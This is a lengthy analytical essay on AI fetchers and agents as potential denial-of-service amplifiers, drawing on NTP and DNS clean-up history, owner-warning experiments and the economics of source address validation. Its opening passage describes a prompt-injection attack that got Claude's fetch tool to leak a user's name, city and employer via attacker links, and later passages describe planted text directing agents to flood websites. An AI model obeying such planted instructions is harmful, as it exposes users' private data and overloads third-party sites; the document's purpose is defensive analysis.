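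*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack this rule is meant to stop. An attacker plants instructions for the model to add the user's private data to the end of an address on the attacker's website and then open it. The attacker could then read the data in the website's log. The tool blocks the request because that address has never appeared in the conversation.

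Ayush Paul got around the rule because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. His website offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to spell out the user's name by following them. The method revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. The Chinese-language documentation still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of links, so the change may apply to the Claude chat product but not to the developers' tool. Developers can switch that source off.

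The rule offers some protection against planted instructions that would make an agent invent thousands of search URLs on someone else's site. But it allows URLs from the user's message, so a dishonest user only has to name the target. The tool checks where a URL came from, which reveals theft of the user's data. To detect a flood, it would have to check how many requests have already gone to that website.

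### What a website can do by itself

Websites can set limits of their own by using robots.txt to keep fetchers away from pages that take a lot of computing to serve, such as search results, while leaving the rest of the site open. This works only on fetchers that obey the file. Perplexity's generally ignores it, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it, Search Engine Journal reports. Changes to the file can also take effect too late to stop a ten-minute attack, since OpenAI says its search systems may need about 24 hours to adjust.

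The IP address lists that AI companies publish are more useful during an attack, because a site can use them to set its own limit. It could accept a combined five requests per second from OpenAI's fetchers and answer the rest with a short error. This is the same token bucket, applied by the site instead of the fetcher. But the server still has to handle every connection, and the site can't separate the attacker's requests from those of honest users.

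Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a general problem with agents, which is that they act for millions of people while hiding each one from the website. One answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for an account without naming its owner. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can use this code to act against a single account behind a shared agent. This would work well against an attacker who uses one account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would have 1,000 codes, so the site would face the same problem as an operator with only a per-account limit.

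#### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets a bot sign its requests, so that a site no longer has to rely on lists of IP addresses. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the mechanism, which works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own domain.
2. The bot uses the private key to sign each request, and adds a header that tells the website where to find the public key.
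3. The website fetches the public key, keeps a copy, and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

The standard is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force approved the first working-group version on September 1, 2026, according to the history of its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, but that few carry a signature so far.

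Signatures would expose impostors such as the scanners that GreyNoise recorded, but not an attack through a real AI service, because those requests would all carry valid signatures. Google also suggests that sites that need to respond quickly can answer first and check the signature afterwards. This is a poor choice under heavy load, because the server has already done the work and can only refuse later requests.

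#### Stored pages and puzzles

Reducing the work each request takes helps no matter who sent it. A site can store finished pages and ignore any part of an address it doesn't recognise, so that a random value at the end no longer forces it to rebuild the page. That would have weakened the WordPress attack of 2014. The site still has to do new work for real searches, but it can limit how many it runs at once for automated visitors and keep the remaining capacity for people.

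Some sites use a proof-of-work challenge, which makes visitors solve a puzzle before they get a page. The visitor's browser typically has to find a number that a fixed scrambling calculation turns into a result starting with a certain number of zeros. For 20 binary zeros, this takes about a million tries on average, while the server can check the answer with a single calculation.

The puzzle raises an attacker's costs when the flood comes from their own machines, but when an AI service makes the visits, the AI company pays for the calculation. A simple fetcher usually can't solve the puzzle. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic's fetch tool did not support pages that rely on scripts in the visitor's browser, so it would have received only the small puzzle page. This protects the server, but it also keeps honest users of the tool from getting the content they wanted. An agent with a full browser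 can solve the puzzle and continue about a second later.

### Blocking or exempting AI visitors

Site owners may lose customers if they block crawlers and agents that might carry an attack. OpenAI excludes sites that opt out of its search crawler from ChatGPT's search answers. Google warns that sending its crawlers the wrong error code can affect how a site appears in its products. A shop that blocks agents may also lose sales if customers start shopping through them.

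Exempting AI visitors from a site's checks creates the opposite risk. On November 17, 2026, Google published a guide for sites that want to ensure Google-Agent has access, and some protection services let a site add it to a list of approved visitors. If the agent's requests then skip every check, an attacker who can direct the agent skips them too, and the attack is more likely to get through when the site is better at recognising the agent.

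The best compromise is probably to exempt a verified agent from identity checks and puzzles but not from rate limits. A site can also set a lower rate limit for fetchers than for search crawlers, because outsiders can direct fetchers more easily. Search Engine Journal points out that sites that disallow both of OpenAI's bots in robots.txt lose their place in the search answers, and the fetcher may visit anyway.

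### Honest users and self-hosted agents

An attacker can use a per-destination limit to block other users' access to a site. Suppose an AI service sends a site at most five requests per second, and honest users already make five. An attacker adds 95 more per second. If the service picks which requests to send at random, 19 out of 20 honest requests fail. Honest users can then rarely reach the site through that service, even though the site is still up.

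Sharing the budget equally among accounts helps only a little. With 100 honest accounts and 1,000 attacker accounts, honest users get about 9% of the budget. Giving priority to accounts with a long normal history would work better, because those are harder for an attacker to get in large numbers. The cache helps most, because if 2,000 people ask about one article within a minute, the service needs only one visit and one token. The limit therefore mainly affects people who want rarely read pages. They can still open the page in their own browser, which they couldn't do if the attack had taken the site down. Large websites could also ask the operator for a higher limit.

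Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to limit because no common operator counts their requests together. If 1,000 of them follow the same planted text and each keeps to one request per second, the target receives 1,000 requests per second. The software's developers can choose a lower default, such as one request to the same site every ten seconds, which would reduce the total to 100 per second, but owners would have to install the update, as with WordPress. Only the target or its content delivery network can count the requests from all the machines together. The same applies to requests from several AI companies, since 20 services that each allow five requests per second could together send the target 100 per second.

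An attacker who runs the agents on their own machines can remove any limit from the software. But that attacker isn't using an AI company's capacity or reputation, and the target can block those machines as it would any other bot.

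## What has made owners of abused servers fix them?

Closing an amplifier mostly protects strangers, so its owner has little obvious reason to do it. Yet in early 2014, owners and internet providers closed or blocked more than 90% of the most dangerous NTP time servers in about ten weeks, while the number of open DNS resolvers hardly changed. That contrast and a few experiments in which researchers warned only some owners are the best guide to how people would respond to similar flaws in AI services and agents.

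### The time-server clean-up of 2014

The weakness was monlist, a diagnostic command that makes an NTP server list its recent clients. Owners could switch it off without affecting timekeeping, and newer versions of the most common server software already protected it from abuse. But most administrators didn't know that attackers could use it, and many ran their servers with the default settings.

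Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, in *Exit from Hell?*, scanned the whole IPv4 internet every week from November 2013. They then helped to warn the owners through several channels at once:

- They worked on public advisories with the CERT Coordination Center, MITRE and Cisco, whose operating system ran on 41% of the vulnerable NTP machines they examined.
- They sent lists of vulnerable addresses to people they knew in the network and security teams of hundreds of large internet providers.
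- Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that collects data on vulnerable machines, informed its subscribers.
- OpenNTPProject, which ran its own weekly scans, started its announcements at the same time.

Czyz and colleagues analysed the OpenNTPProject scans, so there are two separate counts of the decline:

| Date | Servers that answered monlist | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2013 | 1,651,199 | Kührer |
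| January 10, 2014 | 1,405,186 | OpenNTPProject |
| January 24 | 677,112 | OpenNTPProject |
| February 24 | 126,080 | Kührer |
| March 21 | 110,565 | OpenNTPProject |
| June 20 | 87,463 | Kührer |

The two counts don't match exactly (OpenNTPProject still counted 159,629 servers on February 28), but both fell by more than 90%. Kührer's team also checked whether networks had started to block their scanner. A second scanner elsewhere found some servers the first had missed, but far too few to explain the fall.

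About 70% of the decline happened in the United States, where the number of vulnerable servers fell from 1,073,666 in November to 28,415 in February. In Taiwan, 48% of the servers were still open, and in France 35%. In 73 networks, more than 100 vulnerable servers disappeared within a few days and none came back. The providers had probably blocked the traffic for everyone on these networks, since so many owners are unlikely to have acted at the same moment.

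The attacks took longer to decline than the number of vulnerable servers. Among customers of the security company Arbor Networks, NTP's share of attacks above 20 gigabits per second rose from 18% in January to 70% in March, then fell to 41% in April. A record NTP attack of about 400 gigabits per second began on February 10, when roughly three quarters of January's servers were already gone. Czyz and colleagues found that attackers used the remaining servers more heavily, with the average server sending about ten times as many packets to targets as before.

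### How much credit the campaign deserves

General publicity seems to have had little effect by itself. The number of servers stayed steady after the security company Symantec wrote about the attacks in late December. It fell by 15% right after the first advisory and an incomplete list of addresses came out, and by another 43% in the week when providers received the complete list and two more advisories were published. The timing is consistent with the campaign having caused these declines, but the lists and advisories came too close together to separate their effects.

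*Exit from Hell?* includes a rough comparison group. Millions of other NTP servers ignored monlist but answered requests for their software version, a exchange that amplifies traffic about 24-fold. The advisories also applied to these servers, because the same settings change blocks both kinds of request, but the researchers didn't send anyone a list of them. The number of servers that answered version requests fell by about a third, from 7.4 million to 4.8 million.

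But that total includes the monlist servers. Without them, the number fell from 5.7 million to 4.7 million, or 18%. The true fall may be somewhat larger, because a server that stopped answering monlist but still gave its version would have moved into this group. The number of servers on the lists fell by 92%, compared with 18% for those covered only by advisories, which suggests that the lists mattered a great deal.

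But owners of monlist servers also had their own reason to act. Merit Network, an internet provider for schools and non-profit organisations in Michigan, had 50 amplifiers among its customers. The attacks added more than 2% to Merit's total traffic and increased what it paid its own provider. Merit opened a trouble ticket for each amplifier, asked customers to fix them, and limited NTP traffic in the meantime. Colorado State University, which had nine amplifiers, secured them all within a day.

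The French hosting company OVH had an even stronger reason to act. According to Cloudflare's *Technical Details Behind a 400Gbps NTP Amplification DDoS Attack* (2014), OVH's network was one of the largest sources of the February attack, and OVH was itself the target of another attack at about the same time. Owners of servers that only gave out their version had much less traffic to worry about, so the warning was not the only difference between them and the monlist owners.

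Kührer's team concedes that nobody can prove what caused the decline. The most plausible account is that both causes worked together, and that providers learned from the lists which machines were responsible for traffic they had already noticed. NTP traffic peaked on February 11, more than two weeks after the number of servers had halved, so the worst losses can't explain the early repairs. Smaller losses might explain them, since Merit had seen the attacks since December.

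### Why open DNS resolvers lasted longer

In the winter of the NTP clean-up, Kührer's team counted between 23 and 25.5 million open DNS resolvers each week, with no clear decline. A lack of publicity can't be the reason, because the people behind OpenNTPProject had been publishing counts of open DNS resolvers for about a year. Czyz and colleagues found that those counts had not fallen much.

They suggest that the difference lies in the devices. Many open resolvers are home routers, which their owners plug in and forget, while NTP servers more often belong to organisations with professional staff. Home routers are also hard to report, because many internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses. After one week, only 48% of the open resolvers were at the same address, compared with 94% of the NTP servers. A list of open resolvers therefore goes out of date within days, unless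 the provider looks up who had each address when the list was made.

Home devices can't be the whole explanation, though. According to figures from Czyz and colleagues, the number of NTP amplifiers on home connections fell by 86% between January and April 2014, nearly as much as the 94% drop for all others. Few households can have reconfigured their time servers in those months, so their providers probably blocked the command or updated the equipment remotely.

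Blocking monlist is easier than blocking DNS because hardly any legitimate user needs a list of the clients of someone else's server. A provider that blocked all DNS traffic would cut its customers off from the web, so it needs a more careful rule. An owner can't switch a home resolver off either, because the household relies on it. The fix is to make it refuse queries from outside the household. A few resolvers, such as Google's and Cloudflare's, are deliberately open to the public.

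Open resolvers eventually became much rarer. Koch and colleagues put the number of open DNS devices at over 25 million in 2014 and 1.7 million in 2024, and Nawrocki and colleagues cite 2.1 million for 2021. The number therefore took up to seven years to fall by 92%, while the number of vulnerable NTP servers fell that much in ten weeks. People replacing old routers may account for much of the decline in open DNS devices, but neither paper establishes the cause.

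#### Devices that nobody noticed

Transparent forwarders, misconfigured devices that pass on a DNS query with its forged source address, did not decline along with other open DNS devices. There were about as many in 2021 as there had been years earlier, and they now make up around 30% of all open DNS devices.

Owners of transparent forwarders have little chance of noticing the problem. The forwarder handles only the small query, so an attack doesn't slow the owner's connection or noticeably raise the bill. Scanning projects such as Shadowserver don't detect these devices, so they can't warn anyone about them. Koch and colleagues presented their results to network operators, most of whom had not known that transparent forwarders existed.

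The researchers report that sharing their results with operators reduced the problem by 30%. They had no comparison group, so some of the devices might have disappeared anyway. But the number of devices had not been declining before, which makes it more likely that the warnings caused the drop. Many of the forwarders are routers made by MikroTik, so a change in its default settings could in principle prevent many new cases.

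The weekly counts by Koch and colleagues end in January 2025, but more recent attack figures suggest that many open devices remain. Cloudflare's data imply about 620,000 DNS amplification attacks in the third quarter of 2026.

Old flaws have also reappeared on IPv6. In October 2024, ten years after the clean-up on IPv4, Hu and colleagues found 81,833 DNS and 21,691 NTP amplifiers there. They tested only addresses already known to be active, in networks that let forged packets in, so the real numbers are probably higher.

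### Experiments with warnings

Unlike these campaigns, two experiments in 2016 randomly assigned owners to receive a warning or not, and a later one came close.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, wrote to thousands of network operators about three problems. Some had industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and others had firewalls that were looser on IPv6 than on IPv4. A third group had amplifiers that attackers had just used against a university. The researchers emailed some operators directly, with either a short or a detailed message. For others, they asked a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles security problems in its country, to pass the warning on. They then scanned the machines for several weeks. (Their results in the table below are from the first two.)

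In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested ways to warn the owners of 44,790 vulnerable websites. Nearly all the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, and 925 were popular sites with flaws that their owners didn't yet know about. The researchers divided the sites into five equal groups and warned four of them, each through a different channel: standard addresses such as webmaster@, the domain's registered owner, the hosting company, or CERTs and similar bodies. The fifth group received no warning until the experiment was over.

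In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied 1,688 home customers of a European internet provider whose devices ran open DNS resolvers or mDNS, a service that helps devices in a home find one another and that attackers can also use for amplification. The provider quarantined some customers, redirecting almost any website they tried to open to a page explaining the problem. It sent others only an email and did not notify the rest.

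| Experiment | Problem | Most successful warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Exposed control systems | Detailed email to the operator | 3 times the repair rate without a warning |
| Li and colleagues | Loose IPv6 firewalls | Detailed email to the operator | 2.4 times the rate without a warning |
| Li and colleagues | Amplifiers | None | No significant effect |
| Stock and colleagues | Outdated WordPress | Email to the domain's owner | 26.5% fixed, against 23.3% without a warning |
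| Stock and colleagues | Previously unknown flaws | CERTs and similar bodies | 16.8% fixed, against 2.2% |
| Çetin and colleagues | Open DNS and mDNS at home | Quarantine | 87% fixed, against 53% |

Few operators made repairs, despite the large multiples in the first two rows. No more than 18% of operators in any of Li's groups fixed anything, even though fixing a single machine counted.

#### Sender and channel

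Direct contact worked better than intermediaries in Li's experiment. Two days after the warnings about loose firewalls, 9.8% of the operators who had received a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% where national CERTs were supposed to pass the message on and 1.4% where the American CERT was supposed to do so. Li and colleagues suspect that the American team never forwarded the data. *Make notifications great again*, a study of misconfigured name servers, also found that telling operators directly worked better than going through their customers.

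The difficulty is finding an address that somebody reads. For half of the WordPress sites that Stock and colleagues tried to reach through standard addresses, every message bounced. Across all channels, people opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports, but about 40% of the opened reports led to a repair. Thus about 2.3% of all reports were opened and led to a repair, close to the two or three percentage points that the warnings added to the repair rate for WordPress. Most warnings therefore failed before anyone read them. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still lists reliable contact information among the main obstacles for researchers who want to warn many owners at once.

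#### Detail, language and reminders

The content of the message mattered less. Detailed emails did better than short ones at first, but the gap narrowed and was not statistically significant. Messages translated into German and Dutch did worse than English ones, and some recipients suspected a scam because the sender was an American university. A second email had no measurable effect. After talking to providers, Kührer's team had the impression that repeating the warning helped, but talking to someone who knows the sender is different from sending another email to the same unread mailbox.

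#### Why amplifier owners ignored the warnings

The owners in Li's amplifier experiment were very different from those in the 2014 campaign, so the two results don't contradict each other. By the end of 2015, most NTP owners who were willing to act had done so. Those left had ignored earlier warnings and had not responded when attackers used their machines. All five amplifier operators who wrote back for more information wanted logs that proved an attack. The experiment shows how hard it is to get the last owners to act, but it is weak evidence about how to start a clean-up.

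#### Quarantine

Quarantine produced the highest repair rate, partly because it is almost impossible to overlook. Customers could end the quarantine themselves simply by clicking a button, and 86% of those who did had fixed the problem. With email alone, the repair rate was 75%, far above the rates in the other two experiments, perhaps because the message came from a company the customers knew and paid.

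The 53% fix rate among customers who received no warning is probably misleadingly high. Çetin and colleagues counted a device as fixed if it didn't appear in any scan the following month, and nearly 30% of these customers had appeared only once. The provider sent warnings on one day a week, so a device that was open for an afternoon usually ended up in the group without a warning. The benefit of quarantine is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

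About 16% of the customers the provider warned were unwilling to make the repair because they didn't want to change how they used the device, and 11% complained about the disruption. The method also requires a provider that is willing to inconvenience paying customers to protect third parties. This provider could quarantine only 100 customers at a time, and malware infections took priority.

#### Repairs without the owner

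Within a month, 1,134 (13%) of the 8,773 WordPress sites that got no warning moved to a safe version, several times the share that the warnings added. In another case, nine of the popular sites had the same flaw because they all used a script from the same outside company. All nine became safe on the same day, evidently because someone had corrected the script. By chance, none of them was in the group that got no warning, so the warnings look somewhat more effective than they were.

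### What this suggests for AI services and agents

Nobody has tried a comparable clean-up of AI services, so applying these results to them is inference. Four conditions seem to have mattered most: safe default settings, a reachable owner, an easy repair, and few enough remaining amplifiers to limit attacks. A large AI company meets most of these conditions better than the owners of NTP servers did. Agent software on thousands of private computers is probably more like home routers.

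#### Defaults

A safer default protects people who never hear about the problem, but only once they have the new version. WordPress blogs accepted pingbacks for years because the software had the feature on by default. An AI company, however, can change a setting on its own servers and protect every target the same day, as OpenAI did when it disabled the lookup function.

A new limit in agent software would protect targets only from the copies that are updated. Automatic updates would help a lot, but they wouldn't reach people who have modified the software or who turned updates off because an earlier one broke something.

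#### Reaching the owner

Flesch spent about a week trying to find someone at OpenAI who would act, even though it is well known that the company runs ChatGPT. An unread email at an AI company leaves the whole service open to abuse, whereas in 2014 it left open one server out of more than a million. It therefore matters much more at an AI company that someone reads the security mailbox.

People who run agents at home are harder to find than people with open resolvers. Researchers find resolvers by querying every address on the internet and noting which ones answer. An agent normally sends requests but doesn't answer unsolicited ones, so a scan would miss it. An internet provider could quarantine a customer whose agent was flooding a website, but the traffic would look much like ordinary browsing. The agent's developer is in a better position because the software can warn its user or install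 the fix itself.

#### The cost of the repair

Server owners could switch off monlist without removing anything honest users would miss. ChatGPT's lookup function was almost as easy to give up, since it only supplied descriptions of cited pages. But a fetcher's purpose is to open pages, so the company running it has to build limits and accept that it will sometimes refuse an honest request. Adding those limits is more like making a DNS resolver refuse queries from strangers than like switching off monlist.

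A limit slows some tasks for someone running an agent at home. Some customers wouldn't change how they used their devices, which suggests that a noticeable share of agent users would remove the limit if they could. They would have less reason to if the limit were high enough for ordinary tasks.

#### How many can remain

Even a very successful clean-up can leave attackers with enough amplifiers. Most DNS attacks need no more than a thousand, and owners would have to fix more than 99.9% of the 1.7 million open DNS devices to get down to that number. Warning only the owners whose devices attackers are currently using may not help, even though Nawrocki and colleagues found that public scans detect about 95% of those devices. Li and colleagues chose their amplifiers in much the same way, and their warnings had no measurable effect.

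There are far fewer large AI services than DNS servers, so researchers could plausibly check each one and write to every company. But if one message really could have set off 5,000 requests, a single service without limits could be enough for an attack.

Repairing most agents at home could again leave enough of them to overload a small site. Suppose that 20,000 copies of an agent obey the same planted text, and that each sends the target one request per second. If owners fixed 92.4% of them, as with NTP, the remaining 1,520 copies would send 1,520 requests per second, about 30 times what it takes to overload the small shop in the earlier example. To keep the traffic below the 50 requests per second at which the shop fails, owners would have to fix more than 99.75% of the copies. No warning campaign described here came close to that rate, so a limit would have to be in the software before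 most people install it.

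## Who pays for the harm, and who can be made to prevent it?

An attack through an AI service mostly harms the target, but the operator is the one who can limit traffic across all users. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Internet providers have faced the same problem since 2000 with source address validation, which costs the provider money and mainly protects other people's networks. About a fifth of tested networks still let out packets with forged source addresses.

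### When an operator would add a limit

Let *c* be what a limit costs the operator each year, in engineering time and refused honest requests. Let *b* be what the limit saves the operator, and *h* the harm it spares targets. Then:

the operator adds the limit if *b* > *c*

the limit is worth having if *b* + *h* > *c*

Whenever *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *h*, the operator leaves out a limit that would do more good than it costs.

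Suppose a limit costs $200,000 a year and would stop 500 attacks. Each attack sends 30,000 requests, as in the small shop example, and costs its target $2,000. The targets would save $1 million a year. If each request costs the operator a hundredth of a cent, the operator would save $1,500. The table shows how that changes when the operator has more to lose.

| What the operator has to pay for | What the limit saves it | Adds the limit? |
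|---|---|---|
| A fetcher's computing | $1,500 | No |
| An agent's computing, at one cent per page | $150,000 | No |
| A fetcher's computing, and a 2% yearly chance of a scandal that costs $4 million | $81,500 | No |
| A fetcher's computing, and a 5% yearly chance that a large delivery network blocks it, at a cost of $3 million | $151,500 | No |
| A fetcher's computing, the scandal and the block | $231,500 | Yes |
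| A fetcher's computing, and compensation for a quarter of the attacks | $251,500 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, but they show that saving money may almost be enough reason for an agent's operator to add a limit, while a fetcher's operator needs some other reason. If the only other reason is having to compensate targets, they would have to win compensation for about one attack in five before the fetcher's operator added a limit.

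The number of attacks matters just as much. If there are fewer than about 100 a year, this per-destination limit would cost more than the harm it prevents, and nobody has publicly confirmed even one. But the limit would also prevent accidental overloads, such as the burst of fetcher requests that SiliconANGLE reported.

### Source address validation since 2000

Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie described source address validation in RFC 2827, published in May 2000. A provider can spot packets with forged sender addresses by keeping a list of permitted addresses, or by having its routers check whether a reply would go back the way the packet came. The list needs constant upkeep, and a mistake in it cuts off paying customers. The routers' check can reject valid packets when a customer uses two providers, because replies may properly go through the other provider.

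The provider gets very little in return for filtering. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) points out that forged packets are such a small part of a provider's traffic that carrying them costs almost nothing. Customers can't tell whether their provider filters, so filtering doesn't improve its reputation. The target usually can't tell which network the forged packets came from, so it can't block that network or sue it. In the model, the provider's position is even weaker than the one in the first row of the table.

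Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a provider filters forged addresses, because a reliable test has to start inside the network. CAIDA, an internet research centre at the University of California, San Diego, runs the Spoofer project, which has relied on volunteers since 2005. A volunteer's computer sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers, and if they arrive, the provider didn't filter them. Most volunteers are behind a router that uses network address translation (NAT) to let several devices share one address. The router usually blocks the packets or rewrites the forged addresses itself, so tests without NAT reveal more about the provider.

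The table combines figures from *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) with percentages calculated from the counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which covers the most recent year of tests. A network counts if at least one tested part of it let forged packets out.

| Period | IPv4, tests without NAT | IPv4, all tests | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of May 2006 | 20.4% | – | – |
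| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% | 25.2% | 32.1% |
| Latest year | 26.0% | 21.6% | 29.0% |

The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate of about 25% from the same project, so the share has hardly moved in over a decade. The small improvement since 2019 may not be real, because different volunteers test different networks. Among IPv4 address blocks tested without NAT, 18.3% let forged packets out in 2006, 14.9% in 2019 and 15.3% in the latest year. Across 84 measurements, *Martians Among Us* (2025) found a clear upward trend in networks that pass on packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

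Partial adoption of filtering does little to stop determined attackers, because they can rent a server in any network that doesn't filter and reach every amplifier from there. Lone and colleagues call this a weakest-link problem and see no way to overcome it completely.

Poor incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. A network can also protect itself by filtering incoming packets whose source addresses are forged to look internal. Yet Luckie and colleagues found that 67% of the IPv4 networks they could test didn't do this everywhere. Some operators evidently fail to protect even their own networks, perhaps because they lack the time or don't know about the gap.

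#### Which providers filter

Lone and colleagues examined about 340 internet providers in 61 countries and found that 250 of them let forged packets out from at least part of their networks. The known gaps were mostly small, covering 0.12% of addresses at the median provider among the 250, although this figure counts only address blocks where a test got through.

The researchers then examined which of the 250 providers had larger gaps. Providers that had signed their routes, another security measure that partly benefits others, had gaps roughly 30% smaller. Gaps were larger among providers with more open amplifiers in their networks and among providers in countries with less developed communications infrastructure. Revenue and subscription prices made no measurable difference, but those data were missing for 68 providers. This suggests that a provider's willingness to do work that benefits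 others matters more than money.

The effect of provider size is less clear. In the paper's statistical results, larger providers do worse, probably because they must configure more routers, but in its discussion the paper describes smaller ones as doing worse because they lack expertise. A later study by some of the same researchers found that smaller networks with fewer edge routers tended to start filtering sooner, which supports the statistical results.

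### What notices, published names and pledges achieved

The Spoofer project began by privately emailing networks that let forged packets out. In April 2018 it also began posting monthly lists of these networks to network operators' mailing lists. Repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. The project stopped the private emails in December 2018, after sending 1,877, and the rate of repairs didn't fall afterwards. In the United States, the share of failing networks that made a repair rose from 16% in the year before the lists began to 24% in the year after, and in Brazil it rose from 21% to 31%. Luckie and colleagues concluded that public lists work better than private emails, though Brazil was also running a training programme for operators.

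A randomised trial has since cast doubt on that conclusion. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, divided 2,320 operators into a control group and eight groups that received different warnings. Some warnings went directly to the operator, others through a national computer emergency response team or a public mailing list. Some also used psychological nudges, such as a comparison with other operators. No group did significantly better than the control group. Operators in every group made some repairs, including those who had received no warning, so the repairs that followed the Spoofer lists might have happened anyway. (The trial may understate the effect of publicity, because the Spoofer project was already posting to those lists, where operators in the control group could read its reports.)

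According to a follow-up survey, most of the warnings had reached the staff responsible for filtering, who said they lacked time and technical expertise. About half said they planned to filter in the future. In the experiments with WordPress owners, by contrast, most owners never opened the message.

Some networks evidently tolerate being publicly listed. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists 26 networks in the United States and Canada that let forged packets out that month. Three of them first did so in 2016 or 2017. The report also lists six networks as repaired, but one of them let out another forged packet the day after its repair.

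#### The MANRS pledge

In 2014, network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme hosted by the Internet Society. Members promise to follow certain security practices. By August 2019, 159 of its 205 member organisations had committed to source address validation.

The MANRS pledge doesn't seem to have made members any more likely to filter forged packets everywhere in their networks. Luckie and colleagues found that 11% of members' networks let forged packets out in tests without NAT, far below the general rate. But those tests probably came from the members themselves, who had to send MANRS a test result when they joined. In tests behind NAT, which more likely came from visitors, the rate was 25% for members and 22% for networks in general.

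Lone and colleagues were more hopeful in 2020, because only 16 of the 250 failing providers were members. That is weak evidence unless we also know how many of the other 90 or so providers were members, because if six of them were, the membership rate would be about the same in both groups.

MANRS members did better on other promises. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 95% of members' networks met the requirement to register their routes, and more than 83% met the requirement to filter out false route announcements. Members were also more likely than non-members to follow these practices. Both practices are mandatory, and anyone can check them from public routing data. Source address validation is optional for internet providers, and outsiders can't easily check it. That may explain the difference, although networks that already followed the mandatory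 practices also had more reason to join.

Stricter rules don't seem likely soon. In the Internet Society's *Community Survey Results*, published in March 2026, the 38 respondents wanted clearer requirements and better auditing but did not strongly demand stricter requirements. They slightly preferred letting members who break the rules stay on the list, with the bad publicity that might bring. But MANRS now publishes a score for each network operator, so it has more to shame them with than it did in 2019.

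Weak conditions on public money did no better. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to address forged packets in their proposals and to run the Spoofer test, but Luckie and colleagues found no effect. In each of the two years they examined, only two winners ran the test while preparing their applications. The NSF asked only for "potential adoption", so these results are weak evidence of what a firm requirement would do.

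### Are AI companies easier to influence?

An AI company that runs a fetcher differs from a provider that lets forged packets leave its network, mostly in ways that should make the AI company easier to influence.

If a company publishes its IP addresses, the target can usually tell that the requests came from that company's machines, and can then block them, complain publicly or send the company a bill. Outsiders can also test the company's limits using an account and a website of their own, as Chen and colleagues did, whereas a filter against forged packets has to be tested from inside the network. Anyone could publish a table showing how many requests each AI service sends to one site.

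There are also far fewer companies to persuade than the 60,000-plus separately run networks on the internet. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's bots sent 98% of the fetcher requests on Fastly's network, SiliconANGLE reported. In the third quarter, Fastly put ChatGPT's fetcher alone at 68%. The first figure also includes OpenAI's search bot, so OpenAI's share may not have fallen.

Crawling is less concentrated and is becoming even less so. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reproduces Cloudflare data in which the combined share of the main crawlers from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft fell from 85% to 66% in a year. New crawlers can grow quickly. SEOmator reports that ShapBot, from the company Parallel, went from 0.3% of AI bot requests in July 2026 to 6.5% in November. If fetching spreads across more companies in the same way, an agreement among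 five companies will cover less of the traffic each year.

#### Agents on private computers

Agents that people run themselves resemble open DNS resolvers in having many owners who may never hear about a problem. Nobody seems to have published a count of these agents, and traffic data give only a very rough idea of how many there are. Fastly reported that bots made 49% of all requests on its network in January 2026 and that it couldn't verify most of those requests, so unverified bots made more than 24% of the total. By comparison, AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025. Agents that people run themselves could account for more traffic than all identified AI bots, or for almost none, since the unverified group also includes scrapers and attackers. An agent that works in its user's own browser may not even count as a bot.

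These owners are also in a weaker position in the model. A person whose agent sends ten extra requests pays almost nothing for them and has no reputation to lose. The software's developer could set a limit for everyone, but doesn't pay for the traffic and may earn nothing from the software if it is free.

### Pressure without new laws

#### Abuse contacts and bug bounties

The cheapest improvement is for AI companies to have someone read the abuse reports they receive. Flesch's reports about ChatGPT were ignored. But the 2022 trial suggests that reading reports isn't enough, because network staff had read their warnings and still lacked time to act. Whoever reads the reports therefore also needs the authority to switch off a faulty function. Even basic facts about how companies handle such reports are scarce. Researchers at Virginia Tech began surveying both senders and recipients in April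 2026 (Li, 2026, *Survey on IP Address Abuse Reporting Practices and Managements*).

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. It may miss flaws that turn a service into an amplifier, because they don't necessarily expose the company's data or endanger its users. To cover them, the programme's rules would have to explicitly include harm to outside websites and allow small tests against a site the researcher owns. The reward is also likely to be too low if the company bases it on its own losses, which in the example above are $1,500 a year, compared with $1 million for the targets.

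#### Hosts and delivery networks

Companies that carry other companies' traffic can force changes that emails can't. In 2018, the network provider Hurricane Electric and a Portuguese company cut off Bitcanal, a firm that had repeatedly hijacked other people's routes, and others soon did the same. Lone and colleagues suggest that providers could likewise require source address validation before connecting to one another.

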